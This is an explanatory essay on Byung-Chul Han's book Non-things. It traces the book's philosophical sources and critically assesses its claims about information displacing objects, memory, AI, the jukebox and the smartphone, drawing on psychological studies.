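# Byung-Chul Han's Non-things: the shift from objects to information, and the smartphone

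## What is Non-things, and where do its ideas come from?

*Non-things* is a short book of philosophy and cultural criticism about what happens to people when information takes the place that lasting objects once had in their lives. Its author, Byung-Chul Han, was born in Seoul in 1959 and studied metallurgy in Korea before moving to Germany. He studied German literature and theology in Munich and philosophy in Freiburg, where he took his doctorate in 1994, according to the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). He made his name with *The Burnout Society*, an essay on exhaustion in societies that push people to achieve. Ullstein in Berlin later published *Undinge* (2021), the German original of *Non-things*. Polity published Daniel Steuer's 110-page English translation, *Non-things* (2022), with the subtitle "Upheaval in the Lifeworld". The lifeworld is the everyday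 world as people live in it, before any theory about it.

The German title has two senses. Literally, an *Unding* is an un-thing, and Han uses the word for information, which can't be kept or handed down as a physical thing can. In everyday German, though, calling something an *Unding* means it is absurd or outrageous, so the title also expresses a protest that is lost in English. Before Steuer's translation appeared, ArtReview's *How Objects Lost Their Magic* gave the title as "Nonobjects". "Non-things" is probably the better choice, because Martin Heidegger, the philosopher who influenced Han most, distinguished sharply between things and objects.

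Translators also differ over *Infomat*, Han's word for a device that processes information and acts on its user. The word resembles *Automat*, so Steuer writes "infomaton", after "automaton". Rafael Rodrigues Garcia, who translated the Brazilian edition, *Não-coisas* (2022), stays closer to the German with *infômato*. Han's first example of an infomat is a car that keeps its driver informed about the car's condition and his own, an image Han takes from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard.

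Han opens with Yoko Ogawa's 1994 novel *Hisoyaka na Kesshō*, published in English as *The Memory Police*. On a nameless island, hair ribbons, hats, perfume, small bells, emeralds, stamps, and even roses and birds vanish for good. The islanders forget what the things were for and lose their memories too. The memory police arrest anyone who holds on to the past. They kill the protagonist's mother, who hides threatened things in a secret chest of drawers. Eventually body parts disappear as well, leaving only voices drifting through the air.

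Han thinks the present resembles this island, because things are disappearing now too and hardly anyone notices. He grants that there are far more things than before, but says their abundance hides the loss, as information settles in front of them and they fade. His claim is therefore about attention and attachment, so it is harder to refute or confirm than it first seems, because counting household goods would not settle it.

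Han says the likeness fails when it comes to the police. Nobody has to raid a house or arrest anyone, because people's own intoxication with communication has the same effect as the police would, and they experience the result as freedom. He also concedes that life with digital media is less monotonous than life on the island. There is always a new surprise, though each wears off quickly and leaves people wanting another.

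### Arendt, Heidegger, Luhmann and Floridi

The central contrast in the first chapter of Han's *Non-things* is between a terrestrial order, where people can dwell among lasting things, and a digital order, where everything, including things, counts as information. Han builds both ideas largely from other people's concepts.

The idea that things steady human life comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt separates labour, which makes products that people use up almost at once, such as bread, from work, which makes products that last, such as tables. Because a table stays the same while the people around it change, they "can retrieve their sameness, that is, their identity" by coming back to it. Arendt feared that a consumer society would use up its houses, furniture and cars as it uses up bread. Han keeps her account of what things do for people,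 but he sees information, rather than consumption, as the main threat to things.

Han takes most of his remaining vocabulary from Heidegger, the subject of his dissertation. His remark that people have exchanged the earth and the sky for Google Earth and the Cloud draws on Heidegger's 1951 lecture "Building Dwelling Thinking", in which to dwell means to be on the earth and under the sky. Han takes the figure of the hand from *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger argues there that the human being, which he calls *Dasein* ("being there"), gets to know its surroundings by handling them long before it theorises about them. A carpenter at work uses a hammer without studying it, and the tool is "ready-to-hand" (*zuhanden*). If the head comes loose, he stops to look at it, and the hammer becomes merely "present-at-hand" (*vorhanden*), an object with properties. Han replies that this analysis fits a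 world of passive things but needs revision for devices that act and react, because people communicate with an infomat more than they handle it.

Han's use of care is the shakiest of these borrowings. For Heidegger, care (*Sorge*) is the basic structure of human existence, in which people are always ahead of themselves, with a future that matters to them. Han argues that the inhabitant of a smart home has no need to care, because the devices see to everything and artificial intelligence removes the uncertainty of the future. But Heidegger stated in *Being and Time* that he did not mean worry by the word, and that carefree people exist in the mode of care just as anxious ones do. Someone whose thermostat frees them from worrying about the heating still has a future, and so still cares in Heidegger's sense. Garcia ran into the same difficulty as a translator. In a note to the Brazilian edition,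 *Não-coisas*, he explains that Portuguese versions of Heidegger normally use *cuidado* (care), but that he chose *preocupação* (worry) to keep Han's play on related German words.

Heidegger's term thrownness (*Geworfenheit*) means that people find themselves in conditions they did not choose, such as their parents, mother tongue and century, and have to start from there. He calls the fact of having such a starting point facticity. Han draws from this a general opposition between availability, or being there on demand, and whatever nobody can command. In the digital order, people treat themselves as projects to improve without limit, and they treat all of being as information, hence as "available and controllable". Han ties this to things with a pun. The German for "conditioned", *bedingt*, contains the word *Ding* ("thing"), and he writes the noun with a hyphen, *Be-Dingtheit*, so that the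 thing comes to stand for everything in life that people must accept as given.

Han takes his account of information from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who wrote that its cosmology is one "not of being but of contingency". Something is contingent if it is neither necessary nor impossible, so it might have turned out otherwise. For Luhmann, information is a selection from what might have been the case, and so it has to be news. A person who hears the same football result twice learns something only the first time. Luhmann expressed no regret about this, since he was describing how social systems work, but Han does. In Han's view, if information counts only while it is fresh, nobody can linger on it, and a life that revolves around it has little to come back to.

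Han also uses the word "inforg", without naming its source in the text. He writes that the human being is no longer a Dasein but an inforg, one who communicates and exchanges information. His endnote cites *Die 4. Revolution*, the German edition of *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) by Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information. An inforg is an informational organism that lives in an infosphere, the surroundings formed by information and communication. Floridi compares the change to the revolutions of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, which taught people what they had been all along. They had never stood at the centre of the universe, and on Floridi's view they had never been self-contained minds either. Han instead describes a fall from an earlier condition in which people were something else, and Floridi's account includes no such condition.

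### Flusser and the human without hands

Han takes his central term from Vilém Flusser (1920–1991), a Prague-born media philosopher who fled the Nazis to Brazil and later moved to France. On the first page of his opening chapter, Han quotes Flusser's claim that "Non-things are currently entering our environment from all directions"; they are driving out things, and they are called information. The line comes from *Dinge und Undinge* ("Things and Non-things"), published posthumously in 1993. Its two essays on the subject, "The Non-Thing 1" and "The Non-Thing 2", are available in English in Flusser's *The Shape of Things*. A Portuguese version, "Do inobjeto", is an undated typescript, probably from the 1980s.

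In the Portuguese essay, Flusser considers the objection that the world has always contained information. A book contains it, and so does a bottle, since somebody gave the glass its form. He answers that television images and computer data are a new type of information, so soft that they slip through the fingers. They still need a carrier, such as a chip or a cathode tube, but he argues that people can ignore it. His evidence is that hardware keeps getting cheaper and software more expensive. He adds that workers in rich countries now strike for another holiday trip or another school for their children, whereas they once wanted another pair of shoes. He also takes the abundance of throwaway pens, lighters and razors as proof that objects are becoming worthless.

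Han credits Flusser with the word "non-things", but he also owes him much of his first chapter. Like Flusser, he treats hardware as secondary to software and sees a glut of things as a sign of indifference to them. He also finds the world "increasingly intangible, cloud-like and ghostly", much as Flusser found his surroundings growing softer, more nebulous, less palpable and somewhat spectral.

Flusser then imagines the person who will live among non-things. He has no hands, or only withered ones, because there is nothing left to grasp, but he still uses his fingertips to press keys and rearrange symbols. Unlike his ancestors, who were makers (*homo faber*), he is a player (*homo ludens*). He decides instead of acting, and he wants to know, experience and enjoy more than to make and own.

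Han reports that Flusser was somewhat sceptical at first but later described a utopian future in which the lightness of play replaces the fear of having nothing to hold on to. Flusser's point that living among objects is itself a recent habit supports this account. Before the factories, people lived among cows, plants, craftsmen and lords, and the machines and products that replaced them did not make anyone as happy as an earlier generation had expected. In the Flusser Club's *New Man*, the artist Mario Ramiro connects the handless player with Flusser's hope that Brazilian culture might become a model for the world.

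But the essays are much darker than Han's summary suggests. Michael Hanke shows in *Vilém Flusser's Philosophy of Design* that the argument of "The Non-Thing 2" leads to a future society of programmers who are themselves programmed, because everyone who presses keys depends on programs. Flusser calls this "programmed totalitarianism". In another text, translated by Geitz in *Towards No Body*, he compares people in a fully networked society to ants, all brain and fingertips, with an "insatiable greed for new information". "Do inobjeto" ends closer to resignation than to utopia. The new human will still die and will know it. Non-things will help him cover up that fact, as objects did, so they deserve neither worship nor too much fear.

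Han's chief complaint about the handless human is that pressing keys is no freedom at all, and much of this suspicion is already in Flusser. Han measures key-pressing against Arendt's idea of action, in which a person breaks with what exists and begins something new, against resistance. (The German for "to act", *handeln*, derives from *Hand*, which is why both Han and Flusser think that a person without hands cannot act.) Someone who presses keys only picks from what is on offer, as a shopper does, so Han concludes that this "freedom of the fingertips", a phrase he takes from Flusser, is an illusion. In the passage that Han quotes, Flusser writes that there are too many keys for the handless human's fingertips ever to touch them all, and that he therefore has the *impression* of choosing freely. Koppl, in *Die Frage nach der Freiheit*, quotes another passage in which Flusser says that freedom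 of decision turns out to be nothing like freedom, since a machine could make the decisions.

Flusser and Han's main disagreement is about the value of things. In Flusser's essay, objects are mostly obstacles. He calls them "problems" because they block a person's path through life, and living means clearing them away until death, which nobody can clear. Suzana Alpsancar concludes in an encyclopedia entry on Flusser that things that have turned into information can no longer shelter people, but can no longer constrain them either. Han wants things to resist people again, because he argues that there is no action without resistance and that people who only play are easy to rule. He compares a basic income and computer games to the free food and spectacles that kept the Romans out of politics. But he allows that people today still have hands and can therefore still criticise.

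Han argues that people are letting information crowd out the lasting things that gave their lives stability, memory and room to act, and that they do so willingly because it feels like freedom. He develops the argument over eight chapters, on subjects including possession, the smartphone, selfies, artificial intelligence, stillness and, at the end, a jukebox. One chapter, "Views of Things", contains seven shorter pieces on subjects such as ghosts, magic and Heidegger's hand. Ullstein advertised the book as the *Minima Moralia* of the information society, after Theodor Adorno's 1951 collection of short reflections. Tom Whyman, in *Ghost of the Jukebox*, calls it a "terse cultural-theoretical sermon". Han asserts more than he proves. He typically sets up a contrast, quotes a philosopher or takes a German word apart, then moves on without citing a survey or an experiment.

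## What does Han say is lost when information displaces things?

Han uses one of his own books to illustrate what is lost when information displaces things. He keeps Paul G. Shewmon's *Transformations in Metals*, the last book he read as a student of metallurgy, next to the philosophy books on his shelf. Han writes that its yellowed paper and smell warm his heart, and that if he had read it as an e-book, he would have one thing fewer to take down occasionally as a memento. He would have learned the same metallurgy from either version, so the loss he has in mind is not one of knowledge.

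Han argues, roughly, that because things last, people can linger over them, looking without any particular purpose, and can return years later to find them much the same. This is how Arendt's table steadies the people around it. Information, by contrast, matters only while it is fresh, so people cannot linger over it, and a life that revolves around it lacks the fixed points that things supply.

Much of Han's argument also depends on the premise that everything that stabilises a life takes time, including trust, promises, loyalty and responsibility, all of which extend beyond the present into the future. People who are always reacting to the latest information have no time for them. Han calls here for a different politics of time, without saying what it would involve. In an interview about the book, ArtReview's *Byung-Chul Han*, he adds that information also provides poor support because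 people suspect it could just as easily have been something else, so they never quite trust it.

Shops and homes contain more goods than ever, but Han, like Flusser, takes this as a sign of indifference to things. People keep the things they care about, so buying more and more suggests that they care about few of them. He contrasts today's goods with the spectacles and writing brushes that Japanese owners once said goodbye to in a temple ceremony. In *Progressive Dissolution*, an admiring essay in The American Spectator, Omolesky adds a parallel from Jewish tradition, in which synagogues kept worn-out Hebrew books, letters and contracts in storerooms.

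This answer has some merit, since a person with forty shirts need not be attached to any of them. But in an endnote Han also counts the growing scholarship on "material culture" in recent decades as evidence that things are disappearing. He thinks things become a subject for theory because they are vanishing from daily life, and that praise of them is really a farewell. If an abundance of things and an abundance of writing about them both show that things are disappearing, it is hard to see what would show the opposite. How long people keep their belongings, or how often they repair them, would be a fairer test, but Han offers no figures on either.

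Han's inference treats two distinctions as one, between the physical and the digital and between what lasts and what doesn't, and they overlap less than he needs. Luhmann's idea of information, on which Han relies, fits news, which does go stale. But an e-book on metals isn't news, and neither are the letters in a synagogue storeroom, which may interest a reader centuries later. A newspaper is a physical object and is out of date by the evening, and a disposable razor doesn't last much longer. Han could fairly reply that a letter lasts because it is on paper, and that a box of letters is a thing, but this doesn't explain why a file that someone opens every year couldn't steady a life as well. It seems plausible to me that the services on which people do most of their reading make them less likely to return to an old item, because they keep putting the newest one in front of them. But this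 is a claim about habits and product design, and it is much weaker than a claim about the nature of information.

### Possession and access

Han thinks people now believe that the more they experience, the more they are, whereas they used to believe this about what they owned. He therefore considers out of date the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's complaint, in *To Have or to Be?* (1976), that modern society cared more about having than about being. Han's evidence is *Bares für Rares*, a German television programme on which people sell heirlooms and antiques to dealers. He notices that most of the sellers want the money for travel. He also cites the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who predicted in 2000 that access would replace ownership and would probably produce a different kind of person. Uludağ (2026), in *Şey-Olmayanlar*, a review in a Turkish media journal, finds support for Han's idea on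 Instagram, where people post their experiences and the likes and comments become the purpose of having them.

Han uses "possession" to mean something more intimate than legal ownership. He follows the critic Walter Benjamin, who thought owning a thing was the deepest relation a person could have to it. Benjamin's model owner is the collector, who cares about an object's origin and previous owners and doesn't need it to be useful. Han argues that most consumer goods can't become possessions in this sense because they already carry a brand's ideas and emotions, and hardly any of the buyer's own life becomes part of them.

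Han contrasts the worn book with the e-book. A *Handexemplar*, or personal copy, is a book that its owner keeps within reach and marks through use. It has an age, a place of origin and a series of owners, so it can have a fate, as in the Latin saying about books that Benjamin quotes. Han calls e-books "faceless and without history". He says readers don't even need their hands for them, and that no attachment to a book can form without touch.

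The publishers' terms for Han's e-books support him better than this passage does. Under a notice in the e-book edition of *Undinge*, buyers get only a licence for personal use on their own devices and may not redistribute the text. A retailer of the English e-book, *Non-things*, warns that it carries Adobe's copy protection and recommends authorising the reading software with a personal Adobe ID. By contrast, nobody needs an account to open Shewmon's book, and Han can leave it to anyone he likes.

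The point about touch is weaker. A reader can underline passages and write notes in an e-book, and can leave a paperback untouched for thirty years. Han says an object becomes a possession through long use, so the unread paperback should fail his test too. Use leaves traces more easily on paper, and perhaps that is enough for his argument, but the difference is one of degree.

Han also worries that a society does not escape commerce by giving up ownership of things. He argues that industrial capitalism sold goods, while the newer kind also sells what used to lie outside the market, such as hospitality on Airbnb or a platform's "community".

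### Memory

Han objects to digital memory because, he writes, information "can be counted but not recounted", meaning that items pile up without forming a story. He thinks human memory connects events across long stretches of time and gets its meaning from those connections, whereas a data store only grows. He therefore considers Snapchat "stories" misnamed, since each is a series of unconnected moments.

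Han's copy of Shewmon's book is an example. It marks the point where he gave up one life for another, so when he takes it down he remembers a turn in a story. But Han supplies the story, and the book only prompts him to remember it. A dated entry in a reading app could do the same, though perhaps less often, because people seldom come across a file while looking for something else.

Han also says in the preface that people now store huge amounts of data instead of pursuing their memories. He cites no experiments, but psychologists have tested a related claim, that saving something weakens a person's memory of it. Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025), in *The cost of saving*, ran three experiments in which people looked at art on a computer or on their own phones and saved some of the images by photographing them or taking screenshots. They remembered the saved images less well, whichever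 method they used. Screenshots were particularly harmful to memory even though they take the least effort, which counts against the idea that people forget because handling a camera distracts them.

The same team discusses another explanation, cognitive offloading, in which people rely on an external store and so make less effort to remember. Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026), in *Digital amnesia*, suggest that this may happen automatically, because people associate a screenshot with saving. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, had more directly studied the trade-off between doing a task well and remembering it. Their 172 participants copied a pattern and could keep looking back at the original instead of holding it in mind. When the researchers made looking back harder, participants did it less and copied less well, but they remembered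 the pattern more accurately in an unexpected test.

The effect seems fairly robust. *Snap & Write*, a 2025 study of students who photograph lecture slides, reports that earlier researchers found it in both immediate and delayed tests. They also found it both when the same people photographed only some items and when separate groups photographed everything or nothing. The results in *Capturing the Experience*, a museum study from the same year, are more mixed. Taking photographs hurt performance on the first memory test, but there was less of a decline on the later one.

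So Han is probably right that saving can take the place of remembering. But the experiments don't support his contrast between things and information. Diaries and photograph albums are external stores too, and none of the experiments compares a paper store with a digital one. The experiments also measure how well people remember separate pictures or patterns, which is the kind of item-by-item memory that Han considers inferior. They don't test whether people with full phones tell poorer stories about their lives.

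### Truth

For Han, truth also depends on duration. He borrows Arendt's definition of truth as what people cannot change, "the ground on which we stand and the sky that stretches above us". Truth is solid, as a table is, and takes time to establish. New information arrives too quickly for that, so what counts is its short-term effect, and a false report may have more effect than a true one. "Effectiveness replaces truth," Han concludes. Uludağ puts this in psychological terms, arguing that people no longer have patience for anything that takes time, so they consume information without looking into it.

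As a description of a bad day on social media this is accurate enough. As an argument it confuses two kinds of firmness. A fact is firm because nobody can undo what has happened, and that goes for this morning's train delay as much as for an ancient battle. A printed page is firm because the ink stays where it is, and it preserves mistakes as faithfully as facts. If Shewmon got something wrong, Han's yellowed copy still has it wrong, while a publisher could correct the e-book overnight. (A publisher could also falsify the e-book overnight, which would have been a better argument for paper.)

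Arendt's work also fits Han's argument awkwardly here. The definition comes from her 1967 essay "Truth and Politics", where she stresses how fragile facts are. She argues that they could always have been otherwise and that organised lying can remove them from the world. This is very close to the contingency that Han attributes to information and denies to truth. Arendt was also worried about governments, and she was writing long before the digital order that Han blames.

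### Prediction and artificial intelligence

Han complains that life has become unstable, but he also objects to making the future predictable. He argues that people care about the future because it is open and may bring something they can't foresee. Artificial intelligence is meant to remove that uncertainty by using past data to work out what a person will probably want or do and arranging things accordingly. For Han, this leaves "a predictable future in the form of an optimized present" and nothing to care about.

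The metallurgy book helps to explain why Han doesn't see this as welcome stability. The book stayed the same while he became someone else. A system that had learned from his early reading would presumably have recommended more metallurgy. Still, the claim depends on prediction being much better than it usually is. Most forecasts are probabilities, and they often give people more to care about. For example, someone who learns they have a raised risk of an illness has to decide what to do.

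In the chapter on artificial intelligence, Han extends his complaint from the future to thought. He argues that thinking begins when something affects a person, before there are any concepts. "The first thought image is goosebumps," he writes in *the idiots revolution* (2023), an extract from the chapter published in Purple Magazine, and he holds that artificial intelligence cannot think because it cannot get goosebumps. Following Heidegger, he says that a basic mood first opens up the world as a whole, and that philosophies grow out of such moods, Plato's out of wonder and Descartes's out of doubt.

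Han's second point is that data mining finds correlations, such as A often occurring together with B, but doesn't explain them. Following Hegel, he says that understanding why A and B occur together requires a concept that includes both and makes their connection intelligible.

Finally, Han argues that calculation brings nothing new into the world, because a machine learns from the past and chooses among existing options. He says that philosophers make a fresh start by "playing the idiot", a phrase he takes from Gilles Deleuze, and that artificial intelligence is too intelligent to do this.

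AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had left open, which is evidence against part of this. A proof that nobody had before is new in any ordinary sense of the word, and it wasn't on a list of options. It also shows why something must be true, which a correlation never does. And a proof advances from one conclusion to another, which Han writes that calculation does not do.

The results have no bearing on goosebumps. They also have no bearing on what Han calls the new in the emphatic sense, a way of thinking that changes which questions people ask, because people supplied these problems. He could reply that solving a problem someone else has set is just what he means by calculation. But most human mathematicians also spend their lives on problems that someone else posed, so their work would count as calculation too.

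### The jukebox and stillness

Han contrasts all this with what he calls things close to the heart. He explains them through the fox in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who tells the prince that his rose matters because of the time he has given it. For Han, repetition forms such ties, and he notes that the French phrase for learning by heart, *apprendre par cœur*, also refers to the heart. He had never had a piano lesson when he started learning the aria from Bach's *Goldberg Variations*. He took more than two years to learn to play it from memory and has repeated it like a prayer ever since.

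Han's main example is a jukebox. In autumn 2017 he fell while cycling through Berlin in heavy rain and, as he got up, saw a shop full of jukeboxes. He fell in love with a turquoise model from the 1950s and put it in the room with his piano. Playing it is slow. He has to plug it in and wait for the valves to warm up, and then an arm fetches the record and a small brush cleans the needle. He still puts in a coin, although a button would let him play it for free. The crackle of the record gives him goosebumps, which a machine cannot have.

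Han's choice of a jukebox as an example of a thing is odd in ways he only partly admits. He concedes that Heidegger would never have let a jukebox into his collection of things, and he wonders whether it was a kind of sacrilege to take one home from where it used to stand. He doesn't mention that jukeboxes were built to sell access. Customers paid to hear somebody else's record once, which is closer to streaming than to collecting. And if only long use gives a thing a soul, as he writes a few pages later, he should not have been able to fall in love with this jukebox on sight, when he didn't know a single song on it. *Reflections on the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Villainy of Things* (2024), a blog post that is otherwise favorable to the book, suggests that Han gives the status of a thing to whatever he happens to be fond of. That seems a little unfair, because he values the jukebox for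 its bulk, its noise and the trouble it causes him. But if those qualities make it a thing, then resistance is what matters, and neither age nor ownership is essential.

Stillness is the other remedy. Han describes it as a form of attention that depends on being able not to react. He calls this ability negative potentiality and distinguishes it from incapacity. Someone who leaves a message unanswered to keep looking at a tree is exercising it. Stillness does not require the absence of sound, and some sounds can deepen it. Han adds that because stillness produces nothing, it is useless to capitalism.

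Han illustrates this kind of attention with Louis Daguerre's photograph of the Boulevard du Temple in Paris, from about 1838. The street was busy, but the exposure was so long that everything in motion disappeared, leaving buildings, trees and one man who was standing still to have his shoes cleaned. Han suggests that the world might look like this to a divine eye, which sees only what lingers. Omolesky finds this comforting because it implies that the clamour of the present will leave only a blur. The boulevard looks peaceful only because the camera failed to record nearly everyone on it, which makes the photograph a strange ideal for a writer who complains that other people are vanishing from view. Han also does not mention the person cleaning the shoes, whose work kept him moving.

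## Why does Han call the smartphone an infomat and a devotional object?

Han's jukebox is heavy and slow and makes him wait for a song, while the smartphone is light, quick and smooth. He opens his chapter on the smartphone with an older telephone that was more like the jukebox. Walter Benjamin remembered it hanging in a back corridor of his childhood home in Berlin, between the laundry basket and the gas meter. Its ringing terrified him. He groped his way to it in the dark, lifted receivers as heavy as dumb-bells, and was then at the mercy of whoever spoke. Han thinks nobody feels this way about a mobile phone, and that people get a sense of freedom from being able to take it anywhere. He spends most of the chapter trying to show that this sense is mistaken.

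### The talking car and the smart home

Infomats process information and also act on their users. To explain what is new about them, Han draws on Hegel's lectures of 1805 and 1806 about how tools affect the people who use them. A hand tool is inert, so the worker supplies the effort and gets calluses. A machine has its own drive, which spares the worker's hands but also brings factories and factory workers. Han adds a third stage, in which the device also has intelligence and people leave some of their thinking to it. He doesn't deny that this frees them from drudgery, but he objects that the same devices also monitor them.

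The car Han borrows from Baudrillard displays warnings, but it also advises the driver, makes decisions, and may not run if the driver is unfit to drive. Baudrillard was writing in the 1980s, and courts in several countries now make some drunk drivers install a lock that tests their breath before the engine will start. Few people would object to that lock, so a device isn't sinister just because it steers its user's behavior.

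Han's more developed example is the smart home, which he takes from *The New Digital Age* (2013) by Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen, who both worked at Google. They imagine a resident who conducts an "electronic orchestra", changing the heating, light and music with a gesture or a word. The wardrobe delivers a freshly pressed suit because the calendar shows an important meeting, and the car sends a message to his wristwatch showing how long he has before he must leave. In the published English translation, Han calls this house a "smart prison". He argues that the residents follow a rhythm set by unseen actors, and that a bed full of sensors keeps them under surveillance even while they sleep.

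Han quotes the passage at length only in an endnote, but one detail in it supports him better than his own commentary does. The central computer proposes chores for the household robots, and the resident agrees to every suggestion, so he directs little himself. Still, he could refuse, and he is free to leave. How far the house resembles a prison depends on who receives the resident's data and what they can do to him with it, and Han is vague about both.

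In a later chapter Han finds the same change in Mickey Mouse cartoons. *Reflections on the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Villainy of Things* quotes his remark that the early films are funny largely because objects are treacherous and keep defeating Mickey. In the recent ones objects are "obedient tools for solving problems". Han describes connected devices as servants in one chapter and as jailers in another, and he thinks the two go together, since people will tolerate a device in the bedroom, and hardly notice it, only if it does what they want.

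Salvo's *Being Human in the Info-World*, a mostly admiring Christian review, takes Han's term "infomat" to include people, since they pass on data whenever they search, comment or like a post. But Han calls people "inforgs", and the distinction matters because infomats, in his account, act on someone.

Han considers the smartphone the most important infomat of the present. An analogue watch also gives its owner information, but he counts it as a thing because it is also an ornament and its material matters. People look through a phone to the infosphere and barely notice the phone, and one model looks much like another. Han also denies that a phone is a thing because people can't trust it as they trust objects. He told ArtReview that "objects don't spy on us," and he thinks this is why people trust them.

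This second reason doesn't quite fit Han's own account of trust. Later in the same interview, he describes trust as what lets people form good relationships with others about whom they lack knowledge. In that sense nobody trusts a table, because a table can't betray anyone. Things can also incriminate their owners, as a diary or the forbidden objects in Ogawa's novel can. But someone has to find a diary, whereas a phone can transmit its owner's location to distant observers all day. That seems enough to justify Han's suspicion. It doesn't show that the phone is a non-thing, though, because the spying depends on how companies build and connect it. A phone that sent nothing out wouldn't spy on its owner, but it would still be a screen full of information.

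### Touch and availability

Han calls tapping and swiping an almost liturgical gesture that shapes how people relate to everything else. They swipe away whatever doesn't interest them and spread two fingers to enlarge whatever does, so the whole world seems available to them.

The translations differ on how real this availability is. The English edition, which Salvo quotes, has a "digital illusion of total availability", while Garcia's Brazilian version has a digital glow and ArtReview has digital light. The German word is presumably *Schein*, which means both "shine" and "illusion". If availability is an illusion, the world resists people as much as it ever did and they have only stopped noticing, whereas real availability would mean that something in the world has changed. Han seems to claim both, since he says elsewhere in the chapter that the phone is smart precisely because it takes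 away reality's resistance.

Han explains why touch matters by citing Roland Barthes, who called it the most demystifying of the senses and sight the most magical. Han thinks beauty requires distance. People step back from something sublime, and they fold their hands to pray. On a touchscreen, they look with a finger always ready to pick something, so looking becomes a kind of shopping. Han argues that people who order shoes and dinner this way come to treat everything as an order, including other people on the dating app Tinder, where users swipe through photographs of possible partners. He says a "you" becomes an "it" when the other person seems available on demand, because being unavailable in that way is what made them other.

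Han's claim that touch destroys distance and wonder conflicts with his complaint about e-books, which was that no attachment can form without touch. He could answer that paper resists the hand a little and glass doesn't, and he does point out that "object" comes from the Latin *obicere*, to throw against or oppose. But that answer would blame smoothness rather than touch. Han also gives no evidence for his psychological claim that the habit spreads. Shoppers have pointed at goods on market stalls for centuries without, as far as anyone knows, coming to see their neighbours as goods.

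Han also draws on Heidegger, who wrote that in the modern age people turn the world into a picture, meaning that they set it in front of themselves as something to survey and keep at their disposal. Heidegger called the essence of modern technology *Ge-Stell*, usually translated as "enframing", an outlook in which everything appears as stock waiting for use. A forest appears as timber, for example, and a river as a supply of power. Han thinks the camera and the screen have made the phone a pocket version of this, because its users turn whatever they meet into images they can store and send. This explains Tinder better than the argument about the ordering finger does, because an app that shows people as a stack of photographs would encourage users to sort them even if they used a mouse.

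He is also more persuasive about voices and faces. He suggests that people prefer messages to phone calls because a call leaves them more exposed to the other person, and that they often leave out even the greeting when they write. He worries about small children whose carers look at a phone instead of at them, because a child finds support and basic trust in its mother's gaze. In the 1970s, the psychologist Edward Tronick and colleagues showed that babies soon become upset when a mother facing them stops responding. Checking a message isn't quite the same, and parents also used to read newspapers, but the research gives Han's worry some support.

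### The teddy bear and the phone

Han considers a kinder description of the phone, as a sort of teddy bear for adults. The British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called the blanket corner or soft toy that a small child can't be without, and won't let anyone swap or even wash, a "transitional object". The object helps the child move from a world the child imagines controlling to one that contains other people. It belongs to the child but seems to have a life of its own, so the child talks to it and cuddles it.

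Han thinks the comparison between a smartphone and a teddy bear fails, though he admits a resemblance, because people panic when they lose their phones and dislike handing them to anyone else. He writes that nobody cuddles a phone or treats it as a companion, and that people replace it regularly. A teddy bear also offers few stimuli, which leaves room for the child's imagination and steadies its attention, whereas a phone supplies so many that it scatters attention.

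He prefers to liken the phone to "autistic objects", a term he takes from the psychologist Tilmann Habermas's book *Geliebte Objekte* (1996). These are hard objects that a child presses and manipulates repeatedly to feel itself more than it feels the object. They stand in for an absent person without the risks of dealing with a real one. Han uses "autistic" almost as a synonym for "narcissistic", and the Italian magazine Doppiozero repeats both adjectives approvingly in its review. "Autistic" is a bad choice of word because it comes from an older psychoanalytic literature that treated autism as a retreat from other people. Researchers today generally understand autism as a difference in how the brain develops. Han means that the phone encloses its user, which he could have said without using a diagnosis.

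Hardness and repetition don't prove much either. Rosary beads are hard, and believers handle them repetitively. A jukebox is hard too, and Han is proud of having repeated the same Bach aria for years. His remark that people keep buying new phones is stronger, because it suggests that they aren't attached to the object itself. Most copy their photographs and messages across before giving up the old phone, which fits his view that people now feel for information the affection they once had for things.

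Much of what people fear losing with a phone is their connection to someone else, such as a friend's number or a dead father's last message, which fits badly with Han's idea that the phone is a narcissistic object. Some people also keep a parent's worn old handset because the parent's voice is on it. That phone has become a thing in Han's sense, because it has an owner, an age and a history, and nobody could replace it. Han could fairly reply that this is rare and that manufacturers don't design phones for it, but his distinction would then be about how people usually live with phones rather than what a phone is.

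Han concludes that the phone makes people lonely because it shields them from the other. The loneliness then drives them to communicate compulsively, but nobody is really present in this communication, so they end up lonelier. Researchers can test this claim, at least in part.

*Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (Twenge, Haidt, Blake and colleagues, 2021) uses surveys of about a million 15- and 16-year-olds in 37 countries, taken in five separate years between 2000 and 2018, with six questions about loneliness at school. Between 2012 and 2018, loneliness at school rose in 36 of the 37 countries, and it was higher when more young people had smartphones and used the internet heavily. Income inequality, national income and family size did not explain the pattern. The timing fits Han's argument, but Twenge and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove causation. Many other things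 changed in those years, and the questions cover only loneliness at school. Han also thinks lonely people use their phones more, which makes such correlations harder to interpret.

To test cause and effect more directly, Castelo, Kushlev, Ward and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long randomised trial with 467 people, reported in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*. For two weeks, an app blocked all internet access on participants' phones, though they could still call, text and go online on a computer. Their well-being, mental health and ability to sustain attention improved, and 91 per cent of them improved on at least one of these measures. They also spent more time with other people in person, which seems to account for some of the benefit. Many participants didn't keep the block on for the full two weeks, so the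 average effects probably understate the effect on those who did.

The trial gives good support to Han's claims about attention and some to his claims about company, though its main outcomes did not include loneliness. It gives much less support to his claims about touch, because participants still carried the same smooth glass phones and typed messages on them. They lost constant access to everything else, so if Han is right that availability causes the harm, the network probably matters far more than the screen.

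### The rosary and the "like"

Han also calls the smartphone a devotional object, an object that believers handle in worship, such as a rosary. He takes the term from the German theologian Ernst Troeltsch, who wrote about devotional objects that capture the popular imagination. Han claims that every form of domination has such objects, and that they stabilise it by turning submission into a habit of the body. The German word *devot* supports this link between devotion and submission, since it means "servile" despite looking like the English "devout".

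A rosary is a string of beads on which Catholics count their prayers. Like a phone, it is small enough to carry anywhere and keeps the fingers busy. Han calls the "like" a digital amen because users who click it are assenting, knowingly or not, to the system that rules them. He also calls the phone a mobile confessional, in which people expose themselves without pressure from a priest. But he says in the ArtReview interview that they are "no longer asking for forgiveness, but rather for attention".

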